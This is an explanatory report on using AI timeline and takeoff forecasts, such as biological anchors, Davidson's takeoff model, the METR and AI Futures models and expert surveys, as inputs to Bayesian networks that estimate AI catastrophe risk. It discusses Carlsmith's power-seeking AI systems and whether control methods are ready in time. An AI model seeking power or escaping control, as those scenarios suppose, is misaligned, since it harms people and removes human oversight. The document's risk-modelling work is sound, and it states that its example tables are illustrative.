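# Using AI timeline and takeoff forecasts as inputs to causal models of AI risk

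## What is a timeline distribution, and what is a causal risk network?

Researchers studying the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence build two kinds of quantitative model. Timeline models estimate when AI with a stated level of capability will exist, and many also estimate the length of the takeoff, the period from that first milestone to a much higher level of capability. Risk models estimate the probability that such AI leads to a catastrophe, by breaking the catastrophe into linked propositions and assigning a probability to each. A risk model usually needs a date, or something that depends on one, which can come from a timeline model. The MTAIR project, a 2021 collaborative map of the arguments about AI risk, used biological anchors this way. Biological anchors is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 method of estimating how much computation such AI would need by comparison with brains, genomes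 and evolution.

### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI capability arrives. Forecasters often draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the capability has arrived by each year and therefore never falls. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve stays below 100%, the remainder is the probability that the capability arrives after the last year on the chart, or never.

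In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. The experts' answers came to a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

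It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% of probability on "later or never". Multiplying each figure by 0.8 puts it back, and the curve then reads roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The median of that full curve falls in the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate, because it combines medians across a panel and no single expert need hold this curve.)

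The spread of a timeline distribution matters as much as its central estimate. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI very soon. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing such a distribution as "four years" because he thinks nearly everybody will hear "between three and five years".

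Public statements often contain much less than a full curve. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. This gives only one point on his cumulative curve. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), his colleague Demis Hassabis spoke of "two to three years", a range of dates with no probability attached.

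Timeline distributions also go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. (The milestone is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work.) The expert panel's curve may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred, though the experts were closer. The panel also underestimated the pace of progress while its survey was still open. Its experts' median forecast for the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability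 by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May. An error over 18 months suggests that a forecast for 2050 is also too late, but doesn't show by how much.

### What it is that arrives

Forecasters do not all date the same event, and three definitions recur in the models that feed risk estimates.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky proposed the definition in 2016, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recount. (Theirs is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its human authors directed and checked.)

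The two definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) both compare machines with human workers, but they set quite different standards. One, which Sarma and colleagues trace to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other, from the large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, requires unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

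The term "APS system" comes from Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. APS stands for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world accurately enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

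TAI is defined by its effects on the world, HLMI by its performance compared with human workers, and APS by the properties that could make a system dangerous. The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### A risk network with three nodes

A risk network is a model of linked propositions or quantities, each depending on its parents, that yields the probability of a catastrophe. A small one needs only three nodes:

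- *Arrival*: AGI arrives by 2050, between 2051 and 2099, or not before 2100.
- *Readiness*: when it arrives, researchers do or do not have working methods for keeping it under control.
- *Catastrophe*: AI does or does not cause a catastrophe before 2100.

Arrival has an arrow to readiness, and both have arrows to catastrophe. Arrival is an input node because it has no parents inside the network, so its probabilities have to come from outside. Here they are the 40%, 40% and 20% worked out above from the expert panel. Every other number in the table is invented for the example.

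| Arrival | Probability | Methods ready? | Probability, given arrival period | Probability of catastrophe, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 40% | Yes | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| By 2050 | 40% | No | 75% | 40% | 12% |
| 2051–2099 | 40% | Yes | 75% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2051–2099 | 40% | No | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% | – | – | 0% | 0% |

The catastrophe column and the two conditions it depends on, called its parents, form that node's conditional probability table, which lists the probability of catastrophe for every combination of the parents' values. Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives an overall probability of catastrophe of 16%. The probability is about 31% given early arrival and about 9% given late arrival.

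This is a Bayesian network. As *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, sets out, such a network consists of a graph whose arrows never form a loop and a conditional probability table for each node. The probability of any complete combination of values is then the product of each node's probability given its parents:

P(arrival, readiness, catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(readiness | arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival, readiness)

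The chapter illustrates the rule with the textbook network of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, which has exactly the same shape.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can represent causes, but they may record only that one fact is evidence about another. The difference matters when somebody intervenes. If an observer learns that AGI has arrived and that the methods were not ready, the probability of catastrophe is 35%, partly because unreadiness is a sign that AGI came early. If a saboteur instead ensures that the methods will be unready whatever the date, unreadiness is no longer evidence about the date, and the probability of catastrophe, given arrival, is 30%. Only a network whose arrows represent causes gives the right answer in the second case, which is the relevant one for predicting what a policy would do.

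An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with decisions and values. It might add a decision node for how much a government spends on safety research, with an arrow to readiness, and a node that scores the outcomes. The decision node has no probabilities. Instead, the modeller computes the expected score for each level of spending and compares the scores.

A chain of multiplied probabilities is simpler than either a timeline distribution or a causal risk network. Carlsmith's argument has this form: he gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them. In the example, a chain might have three steps: AGI arrives before 2100 (80%), the methods are not ready (50%), and catastrophe follows (35%). The product is 14%, which is two percentage points below the total risk because the chain leaves out catastrophes that happen even though the methods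 were ready.

The chain and the network also respond differently to a new forecast, and this difference matters more to anyone who wants to plug one in. Suppose new evidence shifts the arrival probabilities to 60% by 2050 and 20% for 2051–2099. The total before 2100 is still 80%, so the chain still gives 14% unless someone re-estimates its other two factors. The network now gives 20.5%, even though only its input has changed.

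### Why the date of arrival affects the risk

The arrow from arrival to readiness represents the time available to prepare. Ord says he forecasts transformative AI mainly to learn when AI-related work must be finished, such as solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). An earlier arrival leaves fewer years for that work, though how much this matters is open to dispute. If most useful safety research can't be done until nearly finished systems exist to study, extra decades before then help rather little, and the 25% and 75% in the table should be closer together.

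The direct arrow from arrival to catastrophe also covers the kind of AI that arrives and the state of the world around it. If transformative AI came by 2028, Ord would expect much the same leading companies, the same main techniques and the same American president as in early 2026, and he would bet that a laboratory had recklessly set off a process in which AI improves itself. By 2035, the core techniques may have changed, and a financial bust may have removed today's leading companies. China may have built its own chip industry in response to export controls, or invaded Taiwan. Unemployment from AI could have transformed what regulation voters will accept.

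A late arrival could still be more dangerous in some ways. Ord also thinks that people who warned of AI risk may have lost much of their influence by then, because the events they warned about will not have happened for so many years. The lower risk in the late rows of the table is an assumption, and a modeller could defend the opposite one.

Another reason to doubt that planners should feed timeline forecasts into a calculation is that the forecasting methods are immature. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. This is sensible advice against relying too heavily on the numbers, but they also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help planners much in judging whether a given action would change that chance. A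 risk network is one way to write down such questions, and it still needs a date as its top input.

### Three forms of coupling

A coupling makes the output of a timeline or takeoff model, here called the source model, an input to a risk network. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, is the easiest way to see what can pass through a coupling. In the three-node network, each run draws an arrival period, then draws readiness with the probability for that period, then draws catastrophe in the same way. After 10,000 runs, the share ending in catastrophe will usually be within about half a percentage point of 16%. Three nodes are few enough to calculate this directly, but with dozens of nodes and continuous dates, adding up every combination is seldom practical, so modelers usually simulate instead.

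The output of a source model can be pictured as a large table in which each row is one simulated future. One column holds the year of arrival, another the length of the takeoff, and others perhaps the cost of the largest training run or the number of companies able to pay for it. The whole table represents the joint distribution of these quantities, which includes how they vary with one another. A single column represents a marginal distribution. Correlation is the tendency of high values in one column to share rows with high (or low) values in another. Shuffling each column separately destroys the correlations but leaves every marginal distribution unchanged.

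**Passing a point estimate** means supplying a single number instead of a distribution. In the three-node network, the full distribution gives a risk of 16%. A modeller who instead reads "2050" off the expert survey puts AGI in the early period and gets 31%. One who first accounts for "later or never" gets a median in the late 2050s, puts AGI in the late period and gets 9%. A probability of arrival by one chosen year, such as 80% before 2100, is also a point estimate, since it doesn't show how the probability is spread over the years before and after.

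**Passing a marginal distribution** means giving a model the full distribution for one quantity, or for several quantities without any information about how they relate. The three-node network received a coarse marginal distribution for arrival, with three periods instead of individual years. This was enough because arrival was the network's only outside input.

**Passing a joint distribution** means handing over the rows intact. This matters when the network has a second input from the same source. Suppose that, among the futures in which AGI arrives, half have an early arrival and half have a fast takeoff, and that the probability of catastrophe is 40% when both occur and 10% otherwise. If the two are independent, 25% of these futures have both, and the overall risk is 17.5%. If they tend to occur together, so that 40% of futures have both, the risk is 22%. If they tend not to occur together,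 so that only 10% have both, it is 13%. The marginal distributions are the same in all three cases, so a modeller who received only those could not tell which risk figure was right.

Point estimates are by far the easiest to pass on and explain, and a joint distribution may contain more information than a given network can use. What does a risk estimate lose when we replace the joint distribution with separate marginal distributions, and then replace those with a single number?

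## What do compute-based timeline and takeoff models produce?

A coupling can lose only the uncertainty that the source model included. If the modeller fixed a quantity at a single value, no later step can recover the uncertainty about it. In Biological anchors, for example, Cotra used a very wide distribution for the computation that transformative AI would require, but single trend lines for most of what determines when developers could afford it.

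### From the human brain to a training requirement

As a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive, Cotra's model forecasts when somebody could afford to train a single model whose copies, once widely deployed, would transform the economy. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that "transform" means making the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. The forecast date could be too late, because a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner, or too early, because developers might have the computing power but lack suitable data or training environments.

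The estimate starts with the brain's computing power, which Carlsmith had estimated in a separate report. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each fires roughly once a second. If each firing amounts to between one and ten arithmetic operations (called FLOP, for floating-point operations), the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons would change the total much only if each neuron did over a thousand times more work than a synapse. This is a reply to the usual objection that the brain must do a lot of extra computation outside its synapses, such as inside the neurons.

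Cotra's central guess is that a transformative model would need ten times as much computing power as the brain. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would save computation, but human-made designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than equally sharp eyes and take more resources to make.

Training such a model takes far more computation than running it for a second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the total with this formula:

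training compute = F × H × K × N^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K × N^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds the model must act before it gets the useful feedback that counts as one data point.

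F is centred on 10^16. A ratio of operations to parameters based on existing networks puts N at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The exponent α is about 0.8, so the amount of data needed grows a little more slowly than model size.

H is the largest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while a model learning to run a research project might not get feedback for months. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million. Her central estimates for a brain-sized network therefore range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

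### Six anchors and a seventh possibility

Cotra divides brain-sized networks into three hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons, and adds three others that use different biological comparisons.

| Hypothesis | What determines the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation by one human brain while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
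| Genome anchor | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation by the nervous systems of all our ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

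The lifetime and evolution anchors are at opposite ends of the range. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations, before adjusting for machines learning less efficiently. For the evolution anchor, Cotra suggests that all our ancestors alive at a given time may together have performed about 3 × 10^24 operations per second. Over the 1.2 billion years since the first animals with neurons, that is about 10^41 operations.

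She then lowers the probability of small compute requirements, because if transformative AI needed no more computation than companies had already bought, somebody would probably have built it. She compares this to an efficient-markets argument. Her reference point is AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that used about 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million to train. She gives requirements below that level a probability of roughly zero, reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 by less as the requirement rises, and leaves higher ones unchanged. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon network's, which she took into account when choosing the weights.

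The last row of the table covers the case in which even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra had no way to estimate how much computation would be enough in that case, so instead of using a distribution she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The forecast probability therefore cannot exceed 90% before 2100, however cheap computation becomes. She thought a probability nearer 25% would also be defensible for this row, which would lower the maximum to 75%.

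These weights are subjective, and Cotra told Filan that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. As a check, she gave every anchor equal weight and found a similar probability of arrival within 30 years, but considerably different probabilities for the first five and ten years. The choice of weights would therefore matter fairly little to a risk network that uses only the median, but a lot to one that uses the probability of arrival within a decade.

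### From a training requirement to a date

The second half of the model estimates how much computation a developer could afford each year. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes this estimate as the product of three factors: the operations a dollar buys, the dollars somebody will spend on one training run, and the improvement in algorithms since 2020. Each follows a logistic curve, growing at a steady percentage at first and then levelling off.

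In Cotra's best guess, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys about a million times as much. Spending on the largest training run rises to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, until the total reduction reaches a limit somewhere between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

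Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations and the largest training run would cost $1 billion. If the price halves ten times by 2050, a dollar will then buy about 4 × 10^20 operations. Spending one percent of American GDP, by then about $500 billion, would buy 2 × 10^32 operations. If algorithms have also become a thousand times more efficient, that is equivalent to 2 × 10^35 operations with 2020 methods. This rough estimate is somewhat too high because it ignores the levelling off. It is not far from the middle of the 10^31 to 10^38 range for brain-sized networks, so a median around 2050 is unsurprising.

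The probability of arrival by year Y is then a weighted sum:

P(arrival by Y) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ ≤ A(Y) × gᵢ(Y))

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, and Rᵢ is its training requirement with 2020 algorithms. A(Y) is the number of operations a developer can afford in year Y, and gᵢ(Y) is the improvement in algorithms by then. Suppose that the operations a developer can afford in some year are certain to be enough under the lifetime anchor, 80% likely to be enough under the short-horizon network anchor, 50% under the genome anchor, 20% under the medium-horizon network anchor, and far too few under the others. With Cotra's weights, the probability of arrival by that year is 5% + 16% + 5% + 6%, or 32%. Repeating the calculation for every year gives the timeline distribution.

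### The uncertainty that biological anchors leaves out

In this formula, only the requirement Rᵢ has a probability distribution. The rate at which prices fall, the growth of spending and the limit on each are single numbers. For algorithmic progress, Cotra could enter a different rate and limit for each anchor, but these are fixed within an anchor.

The main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that Cotra's affordability inputs are point estimates, so the final curve leaves out uncertainty about them and is narrower than it should be. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the method as modelling uncertainty in all its parameters, but that is true only in the sense that Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. Rerunning the calculation with a different trend line shows how sensitive the answer is, but it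 doesn't put the uncertainty into the best-guess curve.

The price of computation shows how much this can matter. The same critique points out that prices had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, and gives only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress. Over 25 years, halving every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5 leaves a developer with about a seventh as much computation for the same money. On Cotra's other assumptions, that would delay a 2050 arrival by about four years. Using a single slower rate moves the whole probability curve later, but using a distribution over rates would widen it. A reader's reply to the critique notes that this would raise the probability of very early arrival as well as very late arrival.

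The range between Cotra's alternative forecasts is much wider than four years, because they change several assumptions together. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the figures she considered defensible:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

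Cotra attached no probability to the outer columns, as one commenter on the exercise points out, so they shouldn't be treated as the ends of a confidence interval. Anyone who wanted to average the three columns or sample from them would have to invent weights first.

Even Cotra's best guess is reported in several forms. The spreadsheet's median is about 2052, Cotra rounds it to 2050, and Karnofsky gives "~50%" by 2055. He also reports her 18% by 2036 as "more than 10%". A risk modeller who copies a headline number should know which version it is, though the differences are harmless in a summary for general readers.

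Because the model fixes the trends, the compute requirement varies across its simulated futures, but economic conditions depend only on the year. In every future where transformative AI arrives in 2045, a dollar buys the same amount of computation, and the largest affordable training run costs the same. If a risk network included a variable for how many companies could afford the necessary training run, these simulations would supply a different value for each arrival date, but no uncertainty about the value for any particular date.

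Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her work, that the quantitative estimates were still changing and many inputs weren't well pinned down. She also told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's output, because the model itself might be wrong. She thought this extra uncertainty was smaller than the uncertainty already inside the model, where the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

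*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that an analyst named Crox compared the forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson with later data and found that both had underestimated the annual growth in computation, including gains from better algorithms. Cotra had treated these growth rates as certain when she drew her curve. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They recommend that outsiders stress-test such models and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

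### Davidson's takeoff model

Biological anchors forecasts the date of one event but not how quickly AI improves afterwards. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covers that period too. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

The central quantity in Davidson's takeoff model is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that doubles its chips and halves the computation its algorithms need has four times as much effective compute. The model needs an estimate of the effective compute required to train AI capable of full automation, and biological anchors is one possible source for it. The model also needs the gap, which is the ratio between that requirement and the one for 20% automation. With a gap of 10,000 and effective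 compute growing tenfold every two years, takeoff from 20% to full automation would last eight years.

Takeoff would be shorter in the model because AI contributes to its own improvement. As AI automates more tasks, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the next tasks are automated sooner. Rising economic output and investor interest also fund more chips. Diminishing returns slow takeoff, since each further improvement takes more research than the last. The model recalculates the balance between these forces at each step. Davidson's overall judgement, informed by the model, was that a takeoff of less than three years was about as likely as a longer one.

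A single run takes one value for each input and gives one path, with a date for 20% automation and another for 100%. The Monte Carlo version draws the inputs jointly, because drawing the requirement and the gap separately would produce many impossible futures. For example, suppose the largest training run to date used 10^25 operations and did not produce AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If full automation needs only 10^28 operations, the gap cannot be 10,000, because the 20% milestone would then need just 10^24 and would already have happened.

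### The AI Futures Model and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025 and updated several times in 2026, measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It extrapolates this length and relates it to effective compute to estimate when AI will reach the automated coder milestone. It then projects progress up to superintelligence, through milestones that include a superhuman researcher and, later, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

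The model separates the ability to write code from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Automating coding speeds up research, but experiments still need chips and must be well chosen. The pace of progress after the automated coder arrives therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The quantities that vary between runs include the task length that would indicate an automated coder, the speed of the current trend and the rate at which taste improves.

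The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has far fewer parts, and METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, published enough detail to show what is random in it. METR draws each uncertain parameter independently from a triangular distribution, which is specified by a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. It then calculates some of the model's other quantities from these draws, and two of them end up correlated, although no one chose a correlation for them.

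METR's model uses a single path for the growth of computing power. Computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and by a factor of 2 in 2030, and the yearly factor then falls steadily to 1.25 by 2058. METR chose the later part of this path to approximate the one in the AI Futures Model. In most of the 40 trajectories METR plotted, AI has automated 99% of AI research and development by the early to mid-2030s. The trajectories differ because of uncertainty about software and research, not about how many chips there will be. Like Cotra, METR treats hardware growth as known, although in its model the uncertain part is the response to that hardware.

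### GATE adds the economy

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, connects AI development with a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which allow AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of that output is reinvested. The model therefore calculates spending on AI, which Cotra had to supply as a trend. It also produces paths for computation, automation and economic growth. These would be useful in a risk network that includes unemployment or the incentive to race, since neither can be estimated from a date alone.

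### Early arrival tends to mean a short takeoff

When a model simulates both AI arrival and takeoff, each run produces both an arrival date and a takeoff length. The two can therefore be correlated even if every input was drawn independently. The structure of these models mostly links earlier arrival to a shorter takeoff.

Slowing growth in computing power is one reason. On METR's path, a hundredfold increase takes about five years at the growth rate of the late 2020s and about 21 years at the rate of 2058. If AI reaches its first milestone early, it moves toward the next one while computing power is still growing quickly. If it arrives late, spending has approached its limit and progress depends more on research. AI's own contribution to that research shortens the takeoff in both cases, but hardware still grows faster in the early case.

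The limit on the gap works in the same direction. If AI at the higher milestone needs little more computation than today's largest systems, it will arrive soon, and the gap must be narrow because AI at the lower milestone doesn't exist yet. A much larger requirement allows either a narrow or a wide gap.

There is also an effect with the opposite sign, in which reaching 20% automation earlier goes with a slower takeoff. If full automation requires 10^36 operations and effective compute grows tenfold every two years, AI reaches 20% automation eight years before full automation when the requirements for the two differ by a factor of 10^4, and twelve years before when they differ by 10^6. The wider gap lengthens the takeoff by making it start four years earlier. The extra years of partly automated research would then bring full automation forward as well.

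The dominant effect depends on which input is more uncertain. If the requirement varies over 20 factors of ten, as in Cotra's distribution, and the gap over only a few, most of the variation in dates comes from the requirement, and early arrival tends to go with a short takeoff. Someone who is confident about the requirement but unsure about the gap could use the same equations and find that early arrival tends to go with a long takeoff. The result also depends on which milestone counts as arrival, because a wider gap moves the date of 20% automation much more than the date of full automation.

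To measure the correlation between arrival date and takeoff length, a risk modeller needs the sample runs, or code that can produce them.

| Model | Distributions or curves | Summary figures | Route to sample runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | Training requirement; probability of arrival by each year | Median about 2050; conservative and aggressive alternatives | Public notebook and spreadsheets, with price and spending trends fixed in each forecast |
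| Davidson's takeoff model | Dates of 20% and 100% automation; length of takeoff | About even odds of a takeoff under three years | Public code and interactive version |
| AI Futures Model | Dates of several milestones; time between them | Median date for each milestone | Interactive simulator |
| Simpler model (METR) | Paths of automation and software progress | 99% automation of AI research around 2032 | 40 plotted trajectories and a public notebook |
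| GATE | Paths of computation, automation and economic output | Depend on the chosen settings | Interactive simulator |

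## What must pass between the two models for the risk estimate to be right?

A risk modeller who has a source model's sample runs still has to decide which variables to use. The date of arrival may be enough. The network may also need the length of takeoff, how that length varies with the date, or an earlier variable in the source model, such as the price of hardware. The choice depends on how the probability of catastrophe changes with each of these quantities. In the simplest case, only the date matters.

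### Averaging the risk over the dates

Let T be the date of arrival and C a catastrophe. Then

P(C) = Σ P(T = t) × P(C | T = t)

This weights the risk at each date by the probability of that date, as the three-node network did for broad periods. It is the law of total probability, which requires no causal assumptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI arrives in 2029, 2034 or 2050, and that takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow whatever the date.

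| Arrival | Probability | Risk if takeoff is fast | Risk if takeoff is slow | Average risk | Probability × average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| 2034 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 2050 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 2.25% |

The last column adds up to 27.3%. A modeller who passes on only the median date, 2034, gets 25%, which seems close enough. But passing on the mean date instead, early 2037, gives about 21% if risk falls in a straight line between the dates in the table.

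Jensen's inequality explains why the mean date gives too low an answer. It applies to convex curves, which bend upward, so that a straight line joining any two points on the curve never passes below it. If f is convex, then

E[f(T)] ≥ f(E[T])

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The average of the risks is therefore at least as large as the risk at the average date. Here risk falls by five percentage points a year between 2029 and 2034 but by only about one point a year after that. Arriving five years early adds much more risk than arriving five years late removes. The error grows with the bend in the curve and with the spread of the dates. For a smooth curve and a modest spread, it is roughly half the curve's second derivative multiplied by the variance of the date. If the curve bends downward instead, the inequality reverses and the mean date gives too high an answer.

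The median date can give the wrong risk even when the curve is a straight line. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the figure by about one percentage point. On that line, the risks for 2029, 2034 and 2050 are 43%, 38% and 22%, which average 34.7%. The mean date also gives 34.7%, because the mean is always exact for a straight line, but the median date gives 38%. Timeline distributions tend to have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean later than the median, so the median date overstates the risk when the line slopes down. In the table above, this error partly cancels the one from the bend, which is why 25% came out so close to 27.3%, but the errors may not cancel in other cases.

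Risk also cannot fall below zero, so McAleese's line must flatten when it reaches zero in 2072, which makes it convex over a broad enough timeline. If arrival in 2040 and arrival in 2100 were equally likely, the average risk would be 16% (the mean of 32% and 0%), whereas using the mean date, 2070, would give 2%.

The curve may well bend before then. McAleese notes that alignment research could have diminishing returns, so that risk falls quickly at first and then slowly. But the number of researchers is growing, and their work may become more relevant as the first dangerous systems get closer, which would make risk fall slowly at first and then faster. He guesses that these effects combine into something roughly linear, and adds that the average rate of progress will be linear even if progress itself is not. That second point doesn't help much here, because the averaging formula needs the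 risk in 2035, which an average rate between 2022 and 2072 doesn't determine.

Using the mean date is also a practical problem because many timeline distributions don't have one. Biological anchors gives no date for the probability it puts on "not this century", so a modeller would have to make one up, and the mean would depend heavily on that choice.

### Adding the speed of takeoff

The calculation so far assumed that a fast takeoff was equally likely at every date. But the source models mostly link early arrival to a fast takeoff, so we need to find out how much this link changes the risk estimate.

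It helps to split the risk at each date into two parts. Let a(T) be the risk if takeoff is slow, and let b(T) be the extra risk if it is fast. In the example, b is 60 percentage points for 2029, 30 for 2034 and 5 for 2050. If S equals 1 for a fast takeoff and 0 for a slow one, the risk in any given future is a(T) + b(T) × S. The average of the first part depends only on the dates. The second part is a product, and the average of a product follows the identity

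E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

The covariance, cov(x,y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

The slow-takeoff risk averages 11.5%. The extra risk from a fast takeoff averages 31.5 points, and half of that is 15.75 points, so with independent inputs the total is again 27.3%. Suppose instead that the probability of a fast takeoff is 80% if AI arrives in 2029, 50% in 2034 and 20% in 2050. The overall probability is still 50%, so neither marginal distribution has changed, but the risks for the three dates are now 68%, 25% and 6%, and the average is 32.2%. If the three probabilities are reversed, so that fast takeoffs tend to come with late arrivals, the risks are 32%, 25% and 9%, and the average is 22.3%. The covariance term accounts for the whole difference from 27.3%, adding 4.95 points in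 the first case and subtracting 4.95 in the second.

The marginal distributions limit how far the risk estimate can move. The most dangerous pairing consistent with them makes every 2029 arrival and half of the 2034 arrivals fast, which gives 35.5%. The safest pairing gives 19%. Planners often know how each input is distributed but not how the inputs vary together. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) examines how much such a planner risks by ignoring the correlations, and uses "correlation gap" for the measure of how well a plan made under independence approximates one made for the worst case.

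Correlation changes the average only when the inputs interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If a fast takeoff added 30 points of risk at every date, b would be constant and its covariance with anything would be zero. The overall risk would then be 26.5% however dates and takeoffs were paired, and the two marginal distributions would be enough input for the network.

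Multiplying point estimates is also harmless if the factors are independent and each estimate is a mean. Suppose one factor is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and another is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The product of the means is 12%, and so is the average of the four possible products. If the factors are always high together or low together, the average rises to 16%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes a computer model built on Carlsmith's six premises, relies on the product of the means equaling the mean of the product for independent factors. Medians and "best guesses" do not have this property, even when the factors are independent.

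Inputs can also be correlated because the modeller learned about them from the same evidence. Suppose a reactor is in danger only if two valves of the same type both fail, and engineers think the failure probability for this type is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Neither valve affects the other, but the same probability applies to both, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 0.09%, which averages 0.05%. Treating the two estimates as independent and multiplying their means gives 0.04%, which is a fifth too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and warns that analysts who ignore it will underestimate both the mean risk and the uncertainty about it.

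If two nodes of a risk network, such as the readiness of safety methods and the strength of regulation, both depend on when AI arrives, each run of a Monte Carlo simulation has to use the same arrival date for both. Drawing a separate date for each node would produce futures in which researchers have until 2050 but legislators only until 2029.

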